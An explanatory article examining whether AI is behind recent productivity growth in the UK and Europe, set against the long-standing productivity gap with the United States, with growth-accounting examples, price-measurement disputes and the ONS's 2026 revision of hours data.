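# Is AI driving productivity growth in the UK and Europe? The evidence on the growth gap with the United States

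## What would it mean for AI to be the main driver of productivity growth?

Output per hour, or labour productivity, is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services an economy produces, divided by the hours people work to produce them. Since the mid-1990s it has grown far more slowly in Europe than in the United States, and governments in the UK and the European Union now hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed it up. Most of that hope concerns generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text and computer code on request and became available to the general public in late 2022. People who call AI the main driver of productivity growth can mean several different things, and each needs its own evidence. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how statisticians calculate growth.

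A country can raise its income per person by putting more people to work, having them work longer, or producing more per hour. The number of workers and the hours they can work are limited, so over several decades only output per hour can keep rising. Bank of England staff describe productivity growth as the "primary driver of living standards in the long run" in *Is UK productivity growth low?* (2026), a post on their blog, Bank Underground. Sytsma (2025), in the RAND primer *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, reports that average income in the United States in 2023 was more than 100 times that in South Sudan, and that productivity explains about two thirds of the difference.

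Small differences in the growth rate matter because they compound. At 2% a year, output per hour doubles in 35 years. In August 2026, Bank Underground put average growth in output per hour in the UK's market sector at 0.5% a year from 2008 to 2025. At that rate, doubling takes about 139 years.

### Levels, rates and percentage points

The productivity gap between two economies is the difference in their output per hour, and the growth gap is the difference in how fast output per hour grows. According to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026), the EU produced about three quarters as much per hour as the United States in 2024, a productivity gap of about a quarter of the US level. Output per hour grew that year by 0.2% in the EU and 2.2% in the United States, a growth gap of 2.0 percentage points.

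A gap in productivity growth can close, or even reverse, long before the gap in productivity levels closes. If annual productivity growth rose to 2% in the EU and fell to 1% in the United States, the EU would be growing faster from the first year but would still need about 29 years to reach the US level.

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, and confusing it with a percentage can make a small change look huge. The OECD's preliminary figures show EU productivity growth rising from 0.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025. That is a rise of 1.2 percentage points. It is also a rise of 600%, but that figure tells a reader very little. Similarly, a claim that AI accounts for "half" of productivity growth is clearer when the half is converted into percentage points a year.

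### Splitting growth into its sources

Growth accounting is the standard way of dividing up growth in output per hour:

growth in output per hour = (capital share × growth in capital per hour) + contribution of skills + growth in total factor productivity

Capital means equipment, buildings, software and other lasting assets, and capital deepening is growth in capital per hour worked. The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital as profits and rents, and the rest goes to workers. Total factor productivity (TFP), which the OECD calls multifactor productivity, is the part of output growth that measured capital and labour do not account for.

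The formula comes from a simple model of production in which output is Y = A × K^a × (q × H)^(1−a), where K is capital, H is hours, q is the average skill of workers, A is TFP and a is the capital share. Dividing by hours gives Y/H = A × (K/H)^a × q^(1−a). For small changes, the growth rates of multiplied terms add up, so output per hour grows by a times the growth of capital per hour, plus (1−a) times the growth of skills, plus the growth of A. The income shares can serve as weights if firms pay for each input roughly what it adds to output. In *Forecasting potential output* (2022), the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official forecaster, uses the two-factor version of this model and acknowledges that it rests on "stylised assumptions".

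In the United States, for example, labour productivity in private business outside farming grew by 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital deepening contributed 0.9 percentage points, skills 0.4 and TFP 0.8 (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). Capital per hour grew by 2.3%, which implies a capital share of about 0.4.

In an invented economy, the capital share is 0.4 and output per hour is £50. For some years capital per hour has grown by 2% a year, skills have contributed 0.2 points and TFP has grown by 0.5%, so output per hour has risen by 1.5%, or 75 pence, a year. Then firms start buying AI. Capital per hour now grows by 2.5% a year, and all of the extra is servers and AI software. TFP growth rises to 0.8%, and we assume that AI accounts for 0.2 points of the increase. Output per hour now grows by 2.0%, or £1,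 a year.

| Contribution, in percentage points a year | Before | After | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Skills | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| TFP | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Statisticians cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as a residual. The BLS says its sources include technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the movement of resources between firms. It can also swing with the business cycle. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US growth in output per hour of roughly 2.5% over the year to early 2026 with growth of 0.07% in a TFP measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. A single strong year for output per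 hour is therefore weak evidence of better technology.

### Building AI, selling it and using it

AI can enter the figures by three routes, and they behave quite differently.

National accounts treat spending on data centres, servers and software as investment, so building AI raises GDP straight away, except for the part spent on imports. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that by the third quarter of 2026 US spending on data centres and their equipment had risen 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and that imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that. He also simulated the boom in the Federal Reserve's main economic model and found that GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been.

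Even that 0.3% is a gain in GDP and may not be a gain in output per hour, because construction takes hours of work as well as money. If a wave of building adds 1% to both a country's output and its hours worked, output per hour does not change. If builders produce less per hour than the average worker, output per hour will fall slightly during construction. Furman classes the boom so far as mainly an addition to demand. He left any productivity benefit out of his simulation, and he describes the signs of one in the American data as "debatable and not large".

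Investment raises productivity once the equipment is running and each hour of work has more capital behind it. Imported servers count in full at this stage, because capital deepening doesn't depend on who made the machine. But the capital stock changes slowly. In 2022 the OBR put the UK's annual non-housing investment at about £250 billion, against an existing stock of £4.6 trillion. Raising that investment by a tenth would add roughly 0.5% to the stock in a year, before any extra depreciation. With a capital share of 0.4, that would raise output by about 0.2%.

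*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes how the national accounts treat sales by AI producers, the companies that run data centres and offer AI services. The treatment depends on the buyer. A household's ChatGPT subscription adds to GDP directly, as does computing power that an American data centre sells to a foreign firm. When a domestic carmaker buys the same service, the accounts treat it as an input and subtract its cost from the value of the cars. The AI-producing industries can raise national output per hour by becoming more productive themselves, or by growing as a share of the economy if they already produce more per hour than the rest.

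AI's contribution to productivity growth is hard to measure because statistical offices drew up their categories before the technology existed. The US national accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*), and the UK's industrial classification has no category for it. In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, a Bank of England analysis, Batten uses software development, computer consultancy and data hosting as a proxy, but all three include plenty of work unrelated to AI.

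Firms that don't produce AI, from law firms to carmakers, can gain from it by using it. A carmaker's spending on AI raises productivity only if the company makes more or better cars in the same hours, or the same cars in fewer. In the growth accounts, such gains can appear in any of the three terms. AI software that a firm owns counts as capital, and a better way of organising work counts as TFP. Sytsma suggests that AI could also show up as higher skills, since it helps novices most. That seems doubtful for the official American figures, because the BLS calculates its skills term from the age, education and sex of the workforce, so a novice whom AI makes faster would mostly raise TFP.

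How much each route adds depends heavily on how large the technology is in the economy. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, separate a "production effect" (TFP growth in the industry that makes a technology, times that industry's weight in the economy) from a "use effect" (growth in capital of the new kind, times its share of income). Steam power shows why both start small. Between 1760 and 1800, TFP in steam grew by 3% a year, but the industry's weight was 0.2%, so the production effect was 0.006 percentage points a year. Steam capital per hour grew by 4% a year with an income share of 0.1%, so the use effect was 0.004 points. Together they added about 0.01 points a year to productivity growth. Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to start from a better position, since software already makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a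 share that steam engine production took a century to reach.

### Three claims and how each could fail

Take "main driver" to mean the largest single contribution, which need not be more than half.

Taken most literally, the claim means that AI is the largest source of current growth in output per hour. This is false in the invented economy, where AI supplies 0.4 of the 2.0 percentage points, behind other capital (0.8) and other TFP (0.6). The answer depends on how finely the other sources are divided and on how fast output per hour is growing. An AI contribution of 0.1 points would have been half of the EU's productivity growth in 2024 but less than a twentieth of America's, so the claim is easiest to satisfy where growth is weakest. In Germany, where output per hour fell that year, a share of growth has no meaning.

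The answer also depends on what counts as AI. US output per hour grew by 2% a year from 2017 to 2024, and Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of that, one percentage point, to software and the research that goes into it. On a generous reading, this makes AI the main driver. But their measure covers all software, and the period begins five years before ChatGPT. They justify starting in 2017 on the grounds that Google researchers published the design behind today's language models that year. The figure is therefore not an estimate of generative AI's effect.

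Growth accounting also cannot show what would have happened without AI, because it only adds up contributions. Furman notes that US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. If AI has drawn money away from other projects, its measured contribution overstates the difference it has made. But the accounts can also make growth look weaker than it is early on. Sytsma observes that when a company spends $100 million on developing its own AI model, redesigning its work around it and retraining staff, much of that counts as a running cost, whereas a $100 million factory would count as investment.

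A second claim is that AI is behind the recent pickup in growth. Whether this is true can depend on which earlier period is used for comparison. The Resolution Foundation, a London think tank, used tax records in its *Macroeconomic Policy Outlook* (August 2026) to estimate that UK output per hour grew by 1.1% a year over the two years to mid-2026, after falling by 0.7% a year in the previous two years and growing by 0.7% a year in the late 2010s. (The Office for National Statistics changed its headline method for these figures in November.) The pickup is 1.8 percentage points compared with the previous two years but only 0.4 points compared with the late 2010s. An AI contribution of 0.3 points would be a minor part of the first and most of the second. In the invented economy, AI accounts for 0.4 points of a 0.5-point pickup, so it is the main driver of the pickup even though it is not the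 main source of growth overall.

Timing is the sharpest test of this claim, because a pickup in productivity growth that began before firms had AI needs another explanation. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the US pickup mostly predates generative AI. Highfill and Samuels find that AI raised productivity when they treat it as a force in the economy from 2022, but the result is less robust under a different assumption about timing.

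A second check is to compare industries. The economist Chad Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), an American think tank, reasons that if AI is already raising productivity, growth should have risen more in the sectors that use it heavily than in those that hardly use it. This pattern is necessary for AI to be the main driver of productivity growth, but it falls well short of proving it. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that US industries with more AI use had faster productivity growth, but that AI use explained only a small share of the shift in national productivity growth.

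The remaining claim is that AI explains the gap with the United States. This depends on the difference between AI's contributions to growth in the two places, not on the size of either. Suppose the invented economy has a neighbour that grows by 3.0% a year, with AI supplying 0.6 points. The growth gap is 1.0 point, and AI accounts for 0.2 points of it, or a fifth. AI could even be the largest source of growth in both countries while the gap widened, if it added more to the country that was already ahead. AI cannot have played a large role so far in the gap in productivity levels, because slower European growth had been widening that gap for more than two decades before generative AI reached the public. AI can have added only to the most recent widening.

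## How large is the productivity gap between Europe and the United States?

For several decades before the mid-1990s, Western Europe was catching up with the United States. By 1995, an hour of work in the countries that now use the euro produced almost exactly as much as an American hour, after adjusting for price differences, according to the Dutch bank ING's *The reasons behind Europe’s productivity problem, and how to solve it* (2026). Europe then fell behind, with output per hour rising by 29% in the euro area between 1995 and 2025 and by 85% in the United States, according to *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026).

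Those totals equal annual growth of 2.1% in the United States (the 30th root of 1.85 is 1.021) and 0.9% in the euro area, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. The totals come from the April 2026 version of the study. A summary published in March, the St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026), gives 88% and 30%, which barely changes the annual rates.

The 1.2-point gap probably overstates the difference between the two economies as a whole. Bick and colleagues use BLS data for the United States, and the BLS's headline quarterly figures cover business but not government. Their euro-area data, from the European Central Bank, include public services, where productivity tends to grow slowly. The OECD, which uses whole-economy GDP for both, finds that productivity grew 1.8% a year in the United States and 1.1% in the EU from 1995 to 2024. This 0.7-point gap is also smaller because the EU includes fast-growing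 central European countries outside the euro. It was still enough to lower EU productivity from about 90% of the American level in 2000 to 75% in 2024.

The gap has widened unevenly. American productivity growth was strong in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when businesses were investing heavily in computers and software, and weaker after the financial crisis. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019 and 2.3% a year since then. Europe had no such recovery. *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (Van Ark, 2026), a paper for the Productivity Institute, estimates that output per hour, in 2024 dollars, rose from $88 in 2018 to $102 in 2025 in the United States and from $79 to $81 in the euro area. The gap therefore grew from $9 an hour to $21 in seven years.

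### The latest figures

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Over the same year, euro area GDP rose by 1.3% and hours worked by 0.5%, according to Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% and employment stable in the euro area* (2026), so output per hour grew by about 0.8%. In the EU as a whole, output per hour grew by 1.1%, up from 0.8% in the second quarter, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *EU productivity growth accelerates as Estonia leads with sharpest gains in years* (2026).

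The growth gap between the United States and the euro area was thus about 1.6 percentage points, but the American figure again covers only business. US GDP rose by 2.3%. If hours worked across the whole economy grew by 0.2%, as they did in business, the economy's output per hour rose by about 2.1% and the gap was nearer 1.3 points.

Quarterly productivity figures can change substantially when revised. The BLS first estimated that American business productivity had grown at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, then a month later revised this to 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Ireland also distorts the European figures, because American technology and drug companies book large profits and hold valuable patents and software there. Irish GDP fell by 7.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and rose by 10.7% in the second. Ireland's GDP per hour worked is $136, far more than in any other OECD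 country, but Irish statisticians calculate that national income without the effects of multinationals is only 57% of GDP. Applying that share would reduce Ireland's figure to roughly $77, below the American $84 (in 2020 dollars).

### Differences within Europe

The European average combines countries near or above the American level with others far below it. In the table, the levels for Denmark and Poland are the OECD's for 2024, and the rest are van Ark's for 2025. The growth rates are for output per worker, calculated by subtracting employment growth from GDP growth in Eurostat's figures and averaging over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026.

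| | Output per hour, as % of US level | Recent growth in output per worker, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 110 | 3.3 |
| Germany | 92 | 1.2 |
| Netherlands | 92 | 1.5 |
| France | 87 | 0.5 |
| Euro area | 79 | 0.6 |
| Italy | 73 | −0.3 |
| Spain | 72 | 0.4 |
| Poland | 62 | 3.4 |

Poland was at 39% of the American level in 1995 and has been narrowing its gap while the EU as a whole has lost ground. Stagnation is clearest in France and Italy, where van Ark's figures were the same in 2025 as in 2018, at $89 and $74 an hour respectively. The UK, at $78, was close to the euro-area average, though the Office for National Statistics has since revised its productivity figures.

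An economy can grow quickly without much productivity growth. Spain's GDP grew by about 2.6% over the year, far faster than Germany's, but employment grew by more than 2%, so output per worker rose only slightly. Germany's output per worker rose partly because employment was falling. Estonia had the EU's largest increase in output per worker in the third quarter, 5.7%, as its GDP rose by 2.9% and its employment fell by 2.7%. When mostly low-productivity jobs disappear, average output per worker rises even if no remaining worker has become more productive.

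### Per person, per worker or per hour

Europe looks furthest behind the United States in GDP per person at market exchange rates, but that measure reflects price levels and how much people work as well as productivity.

Market exchange rates are a poor guide to what an economy produces. If the euro falls by 10% against the dollar, euro-area output measured in dollars also falls by 10%, even if production hasn't changed. Economists therefore convert currencies at purchasing power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which the same goods would cost the same in both places. If a burger costs $6 in the United States and €5 in the euro area, its parity is $1.20 to the euro. A PPP for the whole economy combines price ratios like this one for thousands of products.

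Europeans work shorter hours and take longer holidays than Americans, so even at PPP their incomes would be lower if they produced as much per hour. According to *The controversy*, an online note that reconciles the rival estimates, the gap between the United States and Western and Southern Europe (including the UK, Norway and Switzerland) in 2023 was large at market exchange rates, smaller at PPP, and only 6–11% after adjusting for hours worked. For Eastern Europe, the gap per hour was still 42–55%.

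Europe's shorter working hours can explain a good part of why Americans have higher incomes, but not the gap in output per hour, which already accounts for hours worked. Growth rates also depend on whether productivity is measured per worker or per hour. In the second quarter of 2026, EU productivity rose by 1.0% per worker but 0.8% per hour, because the average worker worked slightly longer. Van Ark warns that countries record hours inconsistently, which adds some uncertainty to any comparison of productivity levels.

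### The dispute over prices

Prices are a more serious objection because they affect output per hour itself. One common way to compare countries over time, the constant-price method, converts output at the PPP of a single base year and extends it backwards and forwards using each country's own growth after inflation. The OECD's long-run comparison and van Ark's both use this method. The other common method recalculates the PPP each year from that year's prices.

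The economist Paul Krugman, in *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline*, used current prices and found that the euro area's output per hour was 86% of the US level in 2000 and 87% in 2024.

| Comparison of output per hour | Earlier, % of US level | Latest, % of US level |
|---|---|---|
| EU, constant prices (OECD) | 90 (2000) | 75 (2024) |
| Euro area, constant prices (van Ark) | 90 (2018) | 79 (2025) |
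| Euro area, current prices (Krugman) | 86 (2000) | 87 (2024) |

Krugman's explanation is that the United States specialises in goods whose prices fall. Suppose an hour of work produces $100 of goods in both places, including $10 of computers in the United States and none in Europe. American computer makers then double their output per hour, and competition halves the price of a computer. American output per hour is now $110 at the old prices but $100 at the new ones, while Europe's is $100 at both. Europeans can also buy the cheaper computers. Something like this has happened on a large scale. Krugman cites Chicago Fed research in which information technology makes up 8% of American value added but accounts for almost half of productivity growth since the late 1980s. He concludes that European purchasing power has kept up even though conventionally measured productivity has grown more slowly.

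Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, accept that this mechanism is part of the explanation but reject the conclusion. They argue that comparisons using each year's PPP cannot measure growth because the unit of measurement changes every year. In France, for example, output per hour has grown by 0.85% a year after inflation since the mid-1990s, compared with 1.93% in the United States. When they convert French GDP at each year's PPP instead, the rates become 3.75% and 3.89%. Both rates now include American inflation, and the gap falls from 1.08 percentage points to 0.14. Production is the same in both calculations, but the gap shrinks because the PPP has moved away from what French and American inflation would predict.

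Falling computer prices account for only some of that movement. A national price index tracks what people in that country buy, such as baguettes in France, whereas a PPP has to be based on products sold in both countries. Aghion and colleagues cite work by the economist Robert Inklaar in which the discrepancy remains even after he matches price categories across the two methods, because the products sampled within each category differ.

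Working backwards from today's productivity levels at constant prices implies that Dutch workers produced about 25% more per hour than Americans in 2000. Krugman finds this implausible and distrusts the method because of it. Aghion and colleagues accept the result, and say the Dutch were ahead in 2000 and have declined relative to the United States since.

Both sides agree that output per hour, valued at constant prices, has grown more slowly in Europe than in the United States for three decades. Krugman says he does not think European productivity is mismeasured. His current-price figures bear on what an hour's work can buy, which matters for living standards. They are less useful for judging whether a new technology has raised the quantity people produce in an hour, which growth accounting is used to explain.

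One compromise measure comes from the Penn World Table, a database for comparing countries, which uses PPPs from several benchmark years and national growth rates to fill in the years between them. Van Ark reports that, on this measure, the euro area has stayed at around 80–90% of the American level since the early 2000s, a much more stable result than at constant prices. *The controversy* uses a version of the same data to show that GDP per person in Western and Southern Europe roughly kept pace with the United States from 2000 to 2023, while output per hour lost ground, though by less than at constant prices.

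American statisticians also make larger allowances for improvements in the quality of technology, which lowers measured prices and raises measured output. Van Ark thinks this may have exaggerated the widening of the gap. But he adds that the United States probably has more investment in software, data and reorganisation that the accounts miss, which would have the opposite effect. He concludes that measurement problems are too small to explain most of the divergence. Measurement also affects comparisons within Europe. De Nardis (2026), in *Purchasing Power Parities or National Deflators*, finds that the choice of price measure markedly changes Italy's record against Germany and France since 2005.

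So the price objection makes the size of the growth gap less certain but does not change its direction. It matters most for the years before about 2018. Recent comparisons mostly use 2021 PPPs, and van Ark had to extend these by only a few years in either direction to cover 2018 to 2025. The jump from $9 to $21 an hour is therefore less affected than the long decline before it.

### When the gap opened

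At current prices, the euro area was about as far behind the United States in 2000 as it is now. At constant prices the gap has widened, but only a limited part of the widening could have come after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to Bick and colleagues, American output per hour rose by 43% relative to the euro area's between 1995 and 2025. For half of that to have happened in the last three years, American productivity growth would have had to exceed the euro area's by about 6 percentage points a year. In 2024, a poor year for Europe, it exceeded the EU's by 2.0 points.

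Van Ark's dollar figures fit a recent cause best, because more than half of the $21 gap opened after 2018. If the gap widened at an even pace, it had reached about $16, or three quarters of the total, by 2022. That share is only a rough guide, because large swings in hours and output during the pandemic made the pace uneven. An ECB study cited by ING puts the euro area 18% behind as early as 2019, compared with 10% in van Ark's data for 2018, which would mean that even less of the gap opened in the years of generative AI.

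## How fast is UK productivity growing, and why did the official figures change?

UK output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026). In August, estimates based on its long-standing household survey still showed a fall of 0.2% a year over the previous two years. Much of the difference comes from a change in how the ONS estimates the hours people work. The same change doubled estimated productivity growth for the years between the financial crisis and the pandemic, so claims about British productivity made before September 2026 may no longer hold.

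### Dividing the same output by different hours

Suppose a small economy produces £1,000 of goods and services in 20 hours of work, or £50 an hour. The next year it produces £1,020. If hours fell to 19.9, output per hour rose by 2.5%, to £51.26. If hours rose to 20.3, output per hour rose by only 0.5%, to £50.25. A 24-minute difference in measured hours therefore changes estimated productivity growth by two percentage points, even though output is the same.

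Statisticians estimate a country's total hours worked by multiplying the number of jobs by average hours per job, so an error in either number makes productivity wrong too. If a survey overstated hours by 5% every year, output per hour would always look about 5% too low, but its growth rate would be right. Growth rates are wrong when the size of the error changes, which happened twice in the UK. The household survey's estimate of average hours had been drifting above other sources since the financial crisis, and after the pandemic its count of workers became unreliable too.

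### The survey, the payroll and the component approach

For many years the ONS estimated the number of workers and their hours from the Labour Force Survey (LFS), which questions a sample of households. Response rates fell sharply after the pandemic. They are now close to their earlier level, according to Heys (2026), in *How the ONS measures productivity*, but the recovery also distorts growth rates. As the ONS improved the survey from January 2024, it found employed people it had been missing, and they appeared in the figures as new recruits. Over the six quarters to early 2026, the LFS recorded 377,000 more employees while payroll records showed 133,000 fewer, according to Jun Du's *The boom in the denominator* (Productivity Institute, 2026). Du also cites a warning from James Benford of the ONS that the error ran the other way in the run-up to 2023, when the survey was missing workers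 and so overstated productivity growth.

Payroll records avoid the sampling problem. Employers report staff pay to the tax authority through Real Time Information (RTI), so the count of employees is nearly complete. The ONS began publishing an experimental productivity series from these records in August 2024, and in June 2026 it advised users to prefer it. But RTI leaves out the self-employed, who make up about 11% of UK workers, and doesn't record hours. To calculate output per hour, the ONS multiplied the number of workers by average hours from the LFS, so the payroll series corrected the number of workers but kept any error in their hours.

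The component approach, the ONS's headline measure since 17 November 2026, deals with both. *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK* sets out the method. The ONS starts with the usual paid hours in each job and matches these to what employers report in a separate earnings survey. It then adds overtime, subtracts annual leave, bank holidays, sickness and pandemic furlough, and multiplies the result by the number of jobs. Most of the difference from the LFS comes from matching hours to employers' figures and explicitly deducting annual leave.

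The new method still relies on the LFS for self-employment, and the ONS labels the results "official statistics in development". So far they cover only the economy as a whole. Industry figures are due on 4 March 2027. Regional figures still use the old method, scaled to fit the new national total.

All three methods use the same estimate of output, gross value added, which is close to GDP and rose by 7.9% between 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. On the component approach, hours fell by 0.9% and output per hour rose by 8.8%. On the LFS, output per hour rose by 3.4%, which implies that hours rose by about 4.4%. Output per worker, which does not depend on average hours, rose by 5.6% on the component approach, 5.5% on payroll data and 2.6% on the LFS. The two newer methods therefore give similar estimates of how many people are working, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how long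 they work.

### Comparing the recent estimates

The Resolution Foundation's figure of 1.1% a year comes from *The Macroeconomic Policy Outlook* (Pittaway and Hunsaker, 2026), which combined payroll data, tax returns for the self-employed and average hours from the LFS. *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026), from the London School of Economics, used payroll data to estimate that output per worker rose by 2.8% in total from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.3% on the LFS.

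| Estimate | Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittaway and Hunsaker (payroll and tax data) | Output per hour | Average of annual rates, 2024 Q3 to 2026 Q2 | 1.1% a year |
| Barbas and colleagues (payroll data) | Output per worker | 2024 Q3 to 2026 Q2 | 2.8% in total |
| ONS (component approach) | Output per hour | Year to 2026 Q3 | 2.5% |
| ONS (component approach) | Output per worker | Year to 2026 Q3 | 2.0% |

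These figures are closer than they look. A rise of 2.8% over seven quarters is about 1.6% a year. Pittaway and Hunsaker average eight annual growth rates, the first of which compares the third quarter of 2024 with the same quarter of 2023, so their figure includes a weak period that Barbas and colleagues leave out. The growth rates in the November release imply that the component approach also gives a rise of 2.8% per worker over the seven quarters that Barbas and colleagues studied.

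Output per hour is harder to measure. The component approach shows it rising by about 5.4% over the same seven quarters, nearly twice the rise in output per worker. Almost all of the difference comes from the last quarter of 2024, when output per hour jumped by about 2.6% and output per worker did not change. For both figures to be right, average hours per worker must have fallen by about 2.5% in three months, which looks more like noise in the hours data than a real change in how people work. Since that quarter, both measures have grown by a little over 2% a year.

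Much of the latest annual growth also came from one quarter. Output per hour rose by 1.3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and before that the annual rate was 1.7%. The ONS advises users to focus on longer-term trends. Growth of roughly 2% a year since late 2024 seems a fair central estimate, close to the 1.8% a year that Morgan Stanley's chief UK economist, Bruna Skarica, gives for the private sector in Hargreaves Lansdown's *UK productivity showing sustained improvement, economists say*.

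At that pace, UK productivity has recently been growing about as fast as productivity in the United States and much faster than in the euro area. Its growth since 2019 is more ordinary, at 8.8% in total or about 1.2% a year, because the years before late 2024 were so weak.

### How the past changed

In 2019 the Royal Statistical Society chose 0.3%, the average annual growth of UK productivity in the decade or so after the financial crisis, as its UK Statistic of the Decade. Economists had long called the slowdown the "productivity puzzle". The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) reports that growth under the component approach was 1.0% a year between 2007 and 2019, double the previous official estimate of 0.5%. The ONS prefers to start in 2009, and *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) gives 1.3% a year for the ten years to 2019, up from 0.7%. The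 rates are higher from 2009 because the recession had already pushed productivity down by then.

The revision comes almost entirely from the estimates of hours worked. Total hours in 2024 were 18.5% above their 1997–2007 average on the old method, but 11.1% above it on the new one. The same output therefore comes to 6.7% more per hour, relative to the pre-crisis years, than the ONS previously estimated (1.185 / 1.111 = 1.067). Jessop (2026), in *Six questions and answers on the new productivity data*, finds a similar difference for 2008–2024, with productivity growing by a total of 15.8% on the new figures and 8.7% on the old.

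Output per job grew by about 1.0% a year between 2009 and 2019 on either method, down from 1.7% a year before the crisis on the component approach and 1.9% on the old one. The old estimate that output per hour grew by 0.7% a year in 2009–2019 implies that hours per job rose by about 0.3% a year, whereas growth of 1.3% implies that they fell by about 0.3% a year. The Resolution Foundation calculates that average weekly hours fell by around 5% between 2007 and 2024, while the old series showed a rise of 1%.

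The revisions left GDP and wages unchanged, so the country is no richer than previously thought. Jessop suggests, as a "relatively rosy" reading, that people have taken more of the benefit of higher productivity as time off and less as income. That is probably part of the explanation, though only some of the fall in hours is extra holiday. By the third quarter of 2026, average hours per job were 12.1% below their 1997 level, and the ONS attributes 1.1 percentage points of this fall to annual leave and bank holidays. Shorter usual hours account for nearly half of the fall, and changes in the make-up of employment for about a third.

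The new growth rates moved the UK from second worst to second best in the G7 for 2007–2019, but output per hour is still about 10% higher in France and 20% higher in Germany. If the revisions raised the UK's growth since 2007 but left its current position about the same, it must have started from further behind. An extra 0.5 percentage points a year for 12 years adds up to about 6%, so the UK's relative position in 2007 was roughly 6% worse than the old growth rates implied. The Resolution Foundation concludes that the UK's deficit originated before the financial crisis.

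In November the ONS revised the whole series again, using new output figures and, for 1997–2004, an additional source on hours. The release did not give an updated average for 2007–2019, and Taylor, writing on the same day, still quoted September's 1.3%. The UK still ranked second in the G7 for productivity growth, behind the United States, in each of the three ten-year periods the ONS compared, ending in 2007, 2017 and 2025. The ONS has not yet published a new comparison of productivity levels, so the 10% and 20% figures stand for now. Van Ark's dollar estimates, which predate the revision, put France about 14% and Germany about 20% ahead of the UK.

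With several series available, it is easy to compare the wrong figures, as McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) warn in *Q3 2026*. Comparing Pittaway and Hunsaker's 1.1% with the new 1.3% for 2009–2019 would suggest that growth has not revived, while comparing the latest 2.5% with the old 0.7% would suggest that it has more than tripled. Measured by the component approach alone, growth has risen from 1.3% a year in 2009–2019 to roughly 2% since late 2024.

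### Fewer hours or more output?

Du accepts that measured productivity has picked up but doubts that British firms have become better at what they do. Over the two years to mid-2026, GDP grew by 1.3% a year, well below the 2.0% of 2016–19, while hours worked grew by 0.2% a year. Pittaway and Hunsaker themselves attribute 77% of the pickup from the previous two years to slower growth in hours. Du concludes that this kind of improvement "is not an improvement in capability".

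That does not follow from the 77% alone. A firm's hours can fall by more than its output because it learns to fill the same orders with fewer staff, or because it lets its slowest workers go when trade is bad. The firm has become more capable only in the first case, and splitting growth into output and hours cannot distinguish the two.

One way to test Du's view is to look at how productivity normally behaves when the jobs market weakens. It can be expected to rise, because firms cut hours faster than they scrap machines, which leaves more capital for each remaining hour, and because they tend to lay off their least productive workers first. In the United States, productivity growth does rise predictably when hours growth falls. In the UK the link was weak between 1972 and 2019, and Pittaway and Hunsaker calculate that the recent slowdown in hours would normally have added only 0.3 percentage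 points to productivity growth, about a sixth of the actual pickup. However, they made this calculation before the ONS revised its hours data back to 1997, so the historical link may need to be estimated again.

The loss of low-paid jobs may also have raised average productivity without making anyone more productive. In April 2025 the government raised both the minimum wage and employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax. The Spectator Australia cites the loss since June 2024 of 131,000 employee jobs in retail and wholesale and 93,000 in hotels and restaurants. Together these are about 0.7% of the UK's 34 million workers. If each lost job had produced half as much as the average job, losing them would have raised output per worker by about 0.3%, a small part of the 2.8% that Barbas and colleagues found. Van Reenen, a former adviser to Rachel Reeves, who was chancellor at the time, does not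 think low-paid job losses are the main explanation and told the magazine that "a chunk of this appears to be real".

Pittaway and Hunsaker also find little sign of such a shake-out. Shifts of hours between 19 broad industries contributed almost nothing to the pickup. To check for shifts within industries, they looked at more than 400 occupations. In the year to April 2025, the number of jobs grew by 3.4% in occupations paying below the median and by 1.4% in those paying above it. But these data stop in the month when the higher costs took effect, so they cannot rule out a later loss of low-paid jobs. With investment also flat at about 19% of GDP, Pittaway and Hunsaker think the revival looks like TFP growth, though they consider it too early to credit AI.

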